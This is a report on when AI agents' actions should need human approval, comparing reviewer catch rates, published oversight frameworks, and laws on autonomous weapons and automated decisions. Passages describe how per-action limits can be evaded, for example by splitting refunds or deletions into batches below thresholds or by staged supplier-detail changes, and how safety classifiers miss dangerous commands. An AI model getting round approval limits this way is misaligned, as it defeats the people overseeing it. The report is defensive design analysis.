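People who approve an AI system's actions need enough time to check them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line in the companies' accounts and all of them when it could look up nine. The experiment did not test people, but a person who has time to open only one of a customer's files faces the same limit.

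The approval prompt must also contain the information the user needs to judge the request. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user permits an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the full invoices. The experiment compared four designs.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests approved | Median time |
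|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The improvement at the last step, from a log to a stated consequence, may be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Better information also made people somewhat more likely to refuse safe requests, a drawback that the approval rule includes as *f*.

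Reviewers should form their own judgement before they see the agent's. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it, and cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on an AI system when they had to decide before seeing its answer. A deletion reviewer could mark a record as active or obsolete before learning that the agent has proposed deleting it. Anthropic applied a similar idea to its classifier, which is given the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Adding the explanations and the tools' output made the classifier less accurate in Anthropic's tests.

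Planting known errors, as in an audit, measures *d* and keeps reviewers alert. With 100 planted deletions a day, each of the 21 reviewers would see about five wrong deletions a day instead of one every two days, and one day's results would give the team's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The database must refuse the planted deletions even if a reviewer approves them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cautions that this method measures only whether reviewers find the kinds of errors that someone thought to plant.

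Finally, the reviewer needs real authority to refuse. If the company judges reviewers by how quickly they clear the queue, each refusal counts against them. Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule the system with how often it is known to be wrong. If an agent makes ten errors a day and reviewers never refuse any of its actions, the review is not effective.

### When a second reviewer helps

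Under a two-person rule, an action goes ahead only if two authorised people each accept it. Armed forces use such rules for nuclear weapons, and banks use them for large payments. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. For a single expensive deletion, the second reviewer costs 2 dollars and prevents another 80 cents of loss on average. If the action deletes a whole group of customers and an error costs 500,000 dollars, the second reviewer still costs 2 dollars but prevents an average loss of 80 dollars.

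Two human reviewers can miss the same errors, just as two AI systems can. Suppose half the errors are easy and every reviewer catches them, but each reviewer catches only 60% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 80% on average, but two together now catch 92%. If the second trusts the first, the rate stays at 80%. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's decision, and should ideally use different evidence, such as payment records instead of the customer file. Requiring both reviewers to approve also blocks more safe requests. If each independently refuses 14% of them, about 26% are blocked.

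Anthropic's figures suggest that a careless second reviewer adds little to a classifier. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers had caught these commands at the same rate as the rest, they would have stopped about 16.

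Reviewers with different strengths can catch many more errors together. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also add up across systems.

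### Keeping approval for accountability

The Business Times argues that a bank may need a human checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls. An approval records who accepted what, so a harmed customer or a court has someone to question. Ghanem adds that people who expect to answer for a decision take more care beforehand.

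With reviewers like Anthropic's testers, this benefit would cost the deletion company 13,200 dollars a day, after subtracting what the errors they stop would have cost. Requiring approval might also be unfair, because a person who approves 476 deletions a day would take the blame for errors they had little chance of noticing. Ghanem instead makes a named owner responsible for the agent's limits and their results, without requiring anyone to approve individual actions. This seems better for routine deletions. For a rare and serious action, such as closing a whole group of accounts, a signature costs almost nothing by comparison, and the person signing has time to read what they are approving. In either case, the company should not claim that approval makes the agent safer unless its measurements show this.

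### When good review is impossible

Sometimes a company can't meet these conditions, because there are too many requests, too little time or no one with the necessary knowledge. It can then narrow the action, make it reversible or prohibit it.

Narrowing what an agent may do can leave people fewer decisions to make. If the agent may delete on its own only records that meet a fixed rule, and a person approves each day's 20 exceptions, that person can take 20 minutes over each and finish in under seven hours. People rejected 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of single commands, which suggests that they engage more when the questions are fewer and more meaningful, although they may also reject a plan simply because they would prefer another.

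If staff can restore deleted records and find errors in time, the company can replace approval with a sampled audit. Ghanem predicts that at high volume, such an audit combined with firm limits on the agent catches more errors than requiring approval for every action, but nobody has yet tested this directly.

If neither is possible, the decision depends on the gain *B*. An irreversible deletion has an expected cost of 5 dollars if the agent acts alone, 3 dollars with a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, and 6.32 dollars with one who catches 13.6%. If the deletion is worth 4 dollars to the company, it is worthwhile only with the reviewer who catches 80%. Without such a reviewer, the company should prohibit the agent from deleting these records.

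## How do published frameworks combine the criteria?

An organisation that does not want to calculate an expected loss for every kind of action can adopt a published framework instead. Most frameworks use similar criteria but combine them differently, so the choice of framework affects whether some actions need approval or are prohibited.

### Limits on tasks and limits on actions

In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies limit both the tasks given to agents and the actions agents can take without approval. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, and to have a person approve any action for which "the cost of error is high". Their examples of such actions are resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

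Low-risk tasks sometimes include such actions, as the gym booking showed, although they should not. The agencies therefore recommend designing agents so that they can't move from low-risk work into riskier activities by themselves. They also recommend requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted. A log entry may be worth little, but without the log nobody can find out what else the agent did.

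The agencies advise organisations to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility when choosing safeguards. They don't explain how to combine these three criteria or what counts as high impact. They do say that several AI agents should approve an action when the stakes are moderate, and that a person should also approve it when the stakes are high. Because the errors of AI systems are correlated, approval by several agents gives less protection than the same number of independent checks would.

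The agencies say more firmly that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge the risk of its next step, so it might not ask for approval when asking would help most. For a similar reason, the agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own permissions.

### Five properties and five levels

Ghanem published a more explicit rule in July 2026, for AI systems that write, defend and test software. It rates each action on five properties:

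- Consequence: how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- Reversibility: whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Ghanem considers this the most important property.
- Time-criticality: whether the decision has to be made faster than a competent person can review it.
- Verifiability: whether a check independent of the acting model exists, preferably a conventional program or a formal proof.
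- Adversarial exposure: whether an attacker can influence the action's inputs, or whether the action changes the AI system or its safeguards.

The ratings determine the highest level of autonomy that the organisation may allow.

| Level | What happens | Conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | The system acts, and people find out afterwards or not at all | High reversibility, low consequence, high verifiability and low exposure | Autonomous execution |
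| L3 | The system acts within preset limits, and a person can stop it and later audits a sample | Too urgent for review, with high reversibility or high verifiability; or all the L4 conditions except one | Bounded autonomy |
| L2 | The system acts after a person approves the action | High consequence or low reversibility, with enough time for review | Approval |
| L1 | The system proposes, and a person decides and acts | Low verifiability, with high consequence or high exposure | Prohibition |
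| L0 | A person acts, perhaps with information from the system | None given | Prohibition |

Removing duplicate security alerts can reach L4, for example, and blocking a source of network traffic can reach L3 if the block expires automatically. Merging AI-written code that handles logins needs approval. Some decisions always belong to people, including changing the limits, switching off a safeguard, replacing a model and accepting the remaining risk.

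An action can fit two rows, and Ghanem doesn't specify which one applies. The stricter row seems the better choice, because otherwise a harmless action with low verifiability and high exposure would be limited to L1, while a harmful one with the same ratings would also fit L2 and get more freedom. Even with this rule, an urgent, irreversible action with severe consequences fits L3 if an independent check exists, although Ghanem describes L3 as a level for reversible actions with limited consequences. Following the description is safer in that case than following the table.

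Ghanem proposes an "action envelope" for actions too fast for review. An accountable person decides beforehand which actions the system may take at speed and within what bounds. These actions must be reversible in a time the organisation can tolerate, and people audit them afterwards. An action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it can't wait, the system may not take it.

In the ransomware example, disconnecting a server is urgent and reversible, so it fits L3. But in a list of worked examples, Ghanem allows L3 for isolating a machine only if there is a tested way to restore it automatically, and otherwise requires approval. Staff in the ransomware example reconnect the server by hand, so disconnecting it would require approval, which would raise the cost from 2,000 to 10,400 dollars per alarm.

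Scale is not one of the five properties. Ghanem mentions high volume as a reason for more autonomy, because it overwhelms reviewers, and includes rate limits in some examples. But an action gets the same ratings whether the agent performs it 10 times a day or 10,000. Detection delay is also missing, so an action can count as reversible even if nobody would notice the error in time to undo it.

The framework also leaves out the error probability *p*. Like the military standard's rules for software, it uses the amount of control that people and independent checks have, instead of how often the system fails. It therefore doesn't rely on a number that few organisations know, but it gives a very accurate agent and a poor one the same level.

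### Singapore's documents and a developer's labels

In their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend matching human oversight of AI agents to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Besides approving actions, people can monitor the agent as it works, review its actions in batches or use another AI system to help them. As an agent proves reliable, an organisation can relax its approval requirements.

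The companion report also describes four triggers for approval from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. The trigger for unusual behaviour can partly make up for a missing rule about scale. For example, a single 40-dollar refund is ordinary, but fifty in an hour may be unusual enough to require approval.

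Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, and the requirements for oversight and risk management take effect a year later. Fintech News Singapore reports that in the draft, MAS asked institutions to assess impact, complexity and reliance, and to make their controls proportionate to the risk.

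MAS also worked with banks and technology companies on a framework called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) for agents that make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR covers what an agent may do, how the institution assesses each proposed action before execution, and what records it keeps. SAFR is a proposal, not regulatory guidance, so banks are not required to follow it.

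Developers of agents need rules that software can apply. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe one in a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and edits files:

1. The developer labels each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, clicking a button may be, and scrolling never is.
2. If the label is "always", the system asks the user to approve or reject the action.
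3. If it is "never", the system acts without asking.
4. If it is "maybe", a language model judges whether the user has to approve.

### The same four actions under each framework

The table below applies the frameworks to four actions: a 40-dollar refund, the deletion of one record with a backup, a change to a supplier's bank details, and a bulk deletion without a backup. None of the frameworks rates these exact actions, so the entries are interpretations. They assume that the company can't recover a refund once paid and that no action is too urgent for review. The column for Bengio and colleagues uses the four Singaporean triggers.

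| Action | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Ghanem | Bengio and colleagues | MAS | Mozannar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-dollar refund | Autonomous execution | Approval | Approval | No fixed answer | A model decides |
| One record, with a backup | Autonomous execution unless the record is critical | Autonomous execution, probably bounded | Autonomous execution unless unusual | No fixed answer | A model decides |
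| Supplier's bank details | Approval, if an agent may do it at all | Prohibition, or approval if an independent check exists | Approval | No fixed answer | A model decides |
| Bulk deletion, no backup | Approval, if an agent may do it at all | Prohibition, or approval if an independent check exists | Approval | No fixed answer | Approval if the developer chose "always"; otherwise a model decides |

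The first three frameworks usually let an agent delete a single record that has a backup, but they don't let it delete many records without backups unless a person is involved. MAS leaves each institution to decide these cases itself because it takes what its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, called a principles-based approach, according to Fintech News Singapore.

The frameworks lead to different results for the refund because it is cheap but irreversible. The six agencies base approval on the cost of an error, which here is at most about 40 dollars. Under the Singaporean list, irreversibility alone is enough to require approval. Under Ghanem's rule, the refund fails two of the L4 conditions because the company can't undo it and a dishonest customer can influence the agent's decision.

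If a review costs 2 dollars, even a perfect reviewer is worth the money only when more than 1 refund in 20 is wrong, so approval would be wasteful for most companies. A small design change removes the disagreement. If the company holds each refund for a day, during which staff can cancel it, the refund becomes reversible, fits L3 and no longer triggers approval under the Singaporean list.

Changing the supplier's bank details is the opposite case. Anyone can reverse the edit in seconds, but by then the next payment may have gone to a criminal who prompted the change with a forged letter. A rule based only on whether the edit is reversible would allow it, so the rating should reflect the effect on later payments. In Magentic-UI, an agent that makes this change through a web form only types and clicks, so a fixed label for those actions wouldn't show the risk.

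### Multiplying scores or letting one criterion decide

An organisation that follows the six agencies still has to combine impact, likelihood and reversibility. A common method is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. This can rank actions in the wrong order, as the older car-industry method did. The table compares invented scores with invented estimates of the true values.

| | 40-dollar refund | Bulk deletion of 1,000 records, no backup |
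|---|---|---|
| Impact score | 2 | 5 |
| Irreversibility score | 5 | 5 |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Product of the scores | 40 | 25 |
| Error cost | $40 | $5 million |
| Error probability | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected loss | $0.80 | $500 |

The refund has the higher risk score, but the bulk deletion's expected loss is 625 times larger. The scores rank the two actions wrongly because an impact of 5 counts for only two and a half times as much as an impact of 2, although the deletion's loss is 125,000 times larger than the refund's. Multiplying is fine when the numbers are actual quantities rather than ratings, as in *pL*.

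Ghanem's framework instead uses conditions as vetoes. The bulk deletion needs approval because its consequence is high, however well it does on the other properties. This protects against a serious risk being offset by the other properties, and it doesn't require an estimate of *p*.

Vetoes can also be too strict. A harmless thank-you note needs approval because it fails two of the L4 conditions, as it is irreversible and no independent check can determine whether it is appropriate. The result also depends on where the company draws the line between high and low. Ghanem leaves these thresholds to each organisation's accountable owner and acknowledges that this makes organisations hard to compare.

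A veto works best for actions that might cause losses the company couldn't survive or can't put a number on. Expected loss is the better guide for all other actions.

### Who classifies the action

A fixed list is predictable, and nobody can get an exception by arguing for one. It works well if each action has its own tool, such as one for refunds, but not if the agent uses a general-purpose tool such as a browser.

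A model can take context into account, but it also makes mistakes. Anthropic's classifier missed between 11% and 81% of dangerous actions, depending on the test. Models can also be too cautious. When Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, six considered it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Four specifically wanted to approve payments.

Using a model in this way may conflict with the six agencies' rule that the agentic system should not decide when it needs approval. Magentic-UI's judge makes that decision in each uncertain case, though one could argue that people set the rule and the model only applies it, because the judge is a separate component and developers write its instructions. The arrangement is easier to defend when the action involves a thank-you note than when it involves a supplier's bank details.

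Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an approval gate that first blocks everything on a "deny" list, then permits everything on an "allow" list, and sends whatever remains to a person. Developers fill the lists by judging how reversible and how harmful each action is. An action that nobody foresaw therefore goes to a person, whereas in Magentic-UI it may go to a model. As a result, people get more prompts, which increases approval fatigue.

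A company can combine these approaches by letting the model add to the approvals that the lists require, but never remove any. The model checks the permitted actions for unusual cases, such as a refund for an order that the customer never placed. If it misses one, the company is no worse off than with the lists alone.

### Earned autonomy and capped autonomy

Bengio and colleagues want an agent to earn more autonomy through good performance. Ghanem's table sets a maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action, which a good record alone can't raise. The six agencies combine both ideas by recommending that an agent's autonomy be increased step by step and reduced after failures, but only within low-risk work.

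The next table gives the error probability below which review costs more than the errors it would prevent, even if the reviewer catches every one. It also uses the rule of three to give the number of consecutive error-free actions needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's error probability is low enough for it to act without review. The costs are invented.

| Action | Error cost | Review cost | Required error probability | Error-free actions needed |
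|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40-dollar refund | $40 | $2 | Below 1 in 20 | 60 |
| One record, with a backup | $50 | $2 | Below 1 in 25 | 75 |
| Supplier's bank details | $50,000 | $20 | Below 1 in 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Bulk deletion, no backup | $5 million | $200 | Below 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 |

An agent could earn the right to issue refunds in an afternoon. If the company changes 100 suppliers' bank details a year, the agent would need 75 years to earn that right, by which time the company would have replaced it many times. A track record that takes the stakes into account therefore leads to much the same result as a cap. (With an imperfect reviewer the agent would need fewer error-free actions, because approval prevents less harm.)

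The two approaches lead to different results when a company lets a good record in one kind of action count towards another. Issuing 10,000 correct refunds does not show whether an agent can recognise a forged letter from a supplier. The company should keep a separate record for each kind of action and count every error that a reviewer stopped, because leaving those errors out would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

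Even a long record may not justify autonomy where attackers are involved. A fraudster has little reason to target an agent when a person checks every change it makes. Once the company drops approval, the agent becomes a more attractive target, so its past record may understate the risk. This favours capping the agent's autonomy over bank details, however good its record.

Under Ghanem's framework, a company can still widen an agent's limits, but only through a recorded decision by a named person. That makes it harder for the agent's autonomy to grow through many small exceptions that nobody remembers approving.

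### Splitting a large action into small ones

All these rules can fail if they are applied to one action at a time. If refunds above 100 dollars need approval, an agent can still pay a customer 400 dollars without approval through ten refunds of 40. If a rule on bulk deletion applies from 200 records, an agent can delete 9,950 in 50 batches of 199 without triggering it.

An agent may stay below the limit without trying to evade the rule, because many programs accept only a limited number of records per request and the agent has to divide a large job into batches. An attacker may deliberately choose amounts just below the limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may combine actions in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major problems.

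The obvious remedy is to limit the total. With a daily limit of 1,000 dollars, the agent can issue 25 refunds of 40 dollars before a person has to approve the next one. Several details determine whether this works:

- If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can pay out 2,000 dollars within a few minutes. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this.
- A daily limit of 1,000 dollars still allows about 30,000 a month, so the company may need a monthly limit too.
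- A limit per customer stops repeated refunds to one person but not refunds to 25 accomplices. The company needs a limit on the total as well.
- The count must include every tool that has the same effect. Otherwise an agent that has reached its refund limit could continue with vouchers.

Totals don't help if the steps are of different kinds. Suppose a fraudster sends an agent three messages over a month, all in a supplier's name. The first asks it to update the supplier's telephone number, which the agent does without approval because the change seems harmless. The second asks for a new email address. The third asks for new bank details and goes to a reviewer, who calls the supplier to confirm the request but uses the new telephone number and reaches the fraudster.

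Every step followed the rules, and the reviewer did the correct check but used the wrong number. The company could prevent this by making reviewers use contact details that are at least 90 days old, or by treating any change of contact details as the first step of a change of bank details. To write either rule, someone has to work backwards from the harmful result to the actions that could lead to it. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI made a similar point to US officials, arguing that incidents may come "from the specific order and combination of tool calls".

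Because nobody can list every harmful sequence, Huang and Zhou recommend a second layer of protection against actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". They place the agent inside nested limits, such as an isolated workspace, restricted network access, a maximum number of requests and a spending cap. These limits apply however the agent divides its work. They would cap the refunds and slow the deletions, but they would not stop the fraudster, because changing a telephone number stays well within them. An irreversibility budget has the same weakness if each step has a low score.

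### Do these frameworks reduce harm?

Nobody appears to have compared how much harm agents do with and without any of these frameworks. Ghanem's article reports no new experiment and presents its main claims as testable hypotheses. MAS's guidelines have not taken effect yet. Bengio and colleagues' priorities for future research include finding out which practices work in real use. Huang and Zhou tested only whether their patterns could describe systems in four fields, including lending and healthcare.

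In the Magentic-UI experiments, the system completed 51.9% of a set of general tasks with help from a simulated user who had extra information about each task, compared with 30.3% on its own. This suggests that help from a person makes agents more useful, but the comparison didn't measure whether that help prevents harm. The security tests used attacks and openly risky requests, so they can't show how often the approval rule stops ordinary mistakes. Yan's experiment with permission rules comes closer to measuring this, but the participants wrote their own rules instead of following a published framework.

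Agreement between the frameworks is only weak evidence that they work, because they are based on the same security principles and often the same incidents. Bengio and colleagues also drew on the practices of AI developers, so when their report agrees with a developer's product, it is partly because one influenced the other.

For common actions, a company could run a proper test by randomly assigning actions to two sets of rules and counting the harmful actions, the good actions that the rules blocked and the hours people spent on review. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful under the old rules and the new ones halve that rate, the company needs about 47,000 actions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the deletion agent's errors were independent, it would perform enough actions for both groups in about ten days. For harms that happen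 once in a million actions, each group would need about 47 million, and the same agent would take about 26 years.

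## When is prohibition better than approval?

A company can compare all three answers by calculating the value of each per action. Prohibition is the baseline, with a value of zero, because *B* is already defined as the gain from AI execution over the best alternative.

| Answer | Value per action |
|---|---|
| Autonomous execution | *B* − *pL* |
| Approval | *B* − *c* − (1 − *d*)*pL* |
| Prohibition | 0 |

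The company should prohibit the action when the other two values are both negative. (Waiting and wrong rejections lower the value of approval further.)

Suppose the deletion agent can erase 10,000 customer records with one command, which would save 200 dollars in storage. One erasure in 1,000 is wrong, and a wrong one costs 5,000 dollars per record, or 50 million dollars in total. Reviewing an erasure costs 100 dollars and catches 90% of the errors. The expected loss is 50,000 dollars if the agent acts alone and 5,000 dollars if a reviewer must approve the erasure first. Both losses exceed the 200 dollars saved, so the company should prohibit the erasure.

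The answer changes if a backup makes the error cheaper.

| Error cost *L* | Autonomous execution | Approval | Prohibition | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $150 | $95 | $0 | Autonomous execution |
| $500,000 | −$300 | $50 | $0 | Approval |
| $50 million | −$49,800 | −$4,900 | $0 | Prohibition |

With these numbers, approval is best when an error costs between about 111,000 dollars and 1 million. This middle range doesn't always exist:

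1. By the approval rule, approval is better than autonomous execution when *pL* > *c*/*d*.
2. It is better than prohibition when *pL* < (*B* − *c*)/(1 − *d*).
3. Both can be true only if *c* < *dB*.

Here *dB* is 180 dollars and a review costs 100 dollars, so approval is the best option for some error costs. If the reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, *dB* would be about 27 dollars. The company would then switch directly from autonomous execution to prohibition when the error cost reached 200,000 dollars.

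### Grounds that do not depend on an average

A company may have good reason to prohibit an action even if it can't calculate these values or doesn't trust them. One reason is that the action could cause a loss the company would not survive. If the company has set a separate limit on the chance of such a loss, it should prohibit the action unless it can show that the agent meets the limit.

It may be impossible to show that a system is reliable enough to take a rare and catastrophic action, because nobody can run thousands of realistic trials of that action. Even a machine that never made a mistake would fail this test if its owner had no way of knowing that it was error-free.

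Some decisions are also too fast or too complex for a person to review. An opinion piece on Mondaq, a legal and business commentary site, argues that keeping a human in the loop fails for the agents that most need it, because people can't follow their speed, data and interactions with other agents. The catch rate *d* is then close to zero, so approval is worth no more than autonomous execution minus the cost of the review. The author would let other machines monitor such agents, but expected the necessary tools to take at least another year. Until those tools exist, the company can only choose between autonomous execution and prohibition.

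Requests for exceptions can weaken limits that people set case by case. Suppose ten managers each estimate how often the bulk erasure goes wrong. Nine put it near the true value of 1 in 1,000, and one puts it at 1 in 100,000. On the tenth manager's estimate, erasure with approval is worth 50 dollars, so only that manager asks for an exception. The approver then hears only the most optimistic estimate. A fixed prohibition prevents this, although it also blocks the occasional exception that is justified.

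Military planning shows where such pressure can come from. A revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. According to the doctrine, the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may make completely autonomous systems necessary. A Pentagon official replied, in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the official was describing current practice rather than the future the doctrine foresees.

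These grounds all concern errors or the difficulty of ruling them out. Two other grounds would apply even if everyone knew the machine made no errors.

The first reason for prohibition is that a person must make certain decisions. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". One argument for this is about responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a death caused by a weapon that chose its own target, because neither the programmer nor the commander controlled the choice. This argument is weaker for an error-free weapon, which would kill only people a soldier could lawfully kill. The argument from dignity still applies to such a weapon.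 It holds that a person's life deserves consideration by someone who understands what it means to end it, and that accuracy doesn't give a machine this understanding.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has replied that robots might follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians, more civilians would die under a rule that requires a human decision for the sake of dignity. Supporters of the rule have to accept those deaths or deny that such a weapon is realistic. They also have to ensure that the person really decides, because a soldier who confirms a target every few seconds gives little thought to the lives at stake.

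A second reason for prohibition is that even an error-free machine can be used for a bad purpose. Greater accuracy would make an autonomous weapon that targets people more useful to a criminal. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could acquire such weapons unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

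### What existing rules prohibit

Some laws and political commitments ban a use of AI altogether, some ban AI from acting without a person involved, and others only require oversight.

| Rule | Effect | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments on nuclear weapons | Rule out a decision to use them without a person | Political, not binding |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Requires oversight and senior approval of most autonomous weapons | 2023 text; update ordered in June 2026 |
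| UN talks on autonomous weapons | None yet; proposals would ban some weapons and restrict others | Mandate for two more years |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bans significant decisions about a person without human involvement, with exceptions | In application since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Bans certain uses | In application since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Requires oversight, and confirmation by two people for remote biometric identification | Delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
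| California's law on dismissals | Bans firing decisions by AI alone | Adopted in 2026 |
| State laws on insurers' denials of care | Ban denials without a clinician; Texas bans automated denials even in part | California and Texas laws in force since 2025 |

### Nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons

Nearly every reason to keep machines from making a decision applies to the use of nuclear weapons. The loss has no credible upper limit, and nobody can test the decision in realistic conditions or recall a missile after launch. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over this decision. The commitment covers only the decision, so a computer may still guide the missile. In this report's terms, the commitment requires approval, which only a very small number of people can give.

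An automated system for nuclear retaliation would turn a false alarm into a war. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, nevertheless argues for one, because faster weapons may leave a president too little time to respond, and a system with responses chosen beforehand could preserve deterrence. The gain *B* would be a lower chance that anyone attacks first. But a country can also preserve its ability to retaliate with weapons that survive a first strike, such as those on submarines.

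A newer understanding may go further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). He also said humans should always be "involved" in AI's military decisions. Requiring involvement is weaker than requiring approval, because a general who starts an operation and lets an AI system choose the targets is still involved in it. The White House did not respond to a request for more detail.

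The US Senate's annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to deploy a nuclear weapon. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described it in June. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on human control of nuclear command, because they considered its language too vague. Pravda.Ru is not a reliable outlet, so this report needs confirmation.

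For other weapons, the main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

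The directive requires approval for the weapon rather than for each attack. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before deployment. After that, a weapon has bounded autonomy, which means it may select and attack targets on its own within limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't stay within those limits, it must end the attack or seek an operator's input. The directive does not cover cyber operations.

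That text may no longer be current. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the Pentagon must then review the directive every year. CSIS also argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that picks targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the short deadline. He warned that a hasty revision could lead to deaths among US troops and civilians, and that adversaries might provoke such accidents to turn host countries against American bases.

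Countries have discussed an international rule on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members agreed to develop an instrument within two years but left open whether it will be binding. In October, 163 states had backed a call at the UN to negotiate an instrument. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

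The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons is meant to prevent errors, so better engineering could make it unnecessary for a particular weapon. The ban on targeting people also rests on the view that machines should not make decisions to target people, and better engineering would not resolve that objection.

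### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender therefore normally may not let software refuse a loan by itself. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human review the decision, and can contest it. This replaces approval before the decision with review afterwards, which helps only if the decision can still be reversed.

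The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who always agrees with the machine. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. A German credit agency argued that it had decided nothing, because it only calculated scores and banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Whether a decision counts as automated therefore depends on whether the person's judgement makes a difference.

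Under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, some uses of AI are unlawful even with approval. These include certain forms of social scoring, and systems that infer employees' or students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. In the act's preamble, legislators justified the ban on emotion recognition by citing both doubts about whether it works and the imbalance of power at work and in school. More accurate systems would address only the first concern. Article 5 also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. This ban rests on the principle that people should be judged by what they have actually done, which even perfectly accurate predictions would violate.

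Article 14 of the act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be designed so that people can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Under this oversight, most high-risk systems may still act without approval of each decision. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows some exceptions for police and border authorities. An amending law in force since July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

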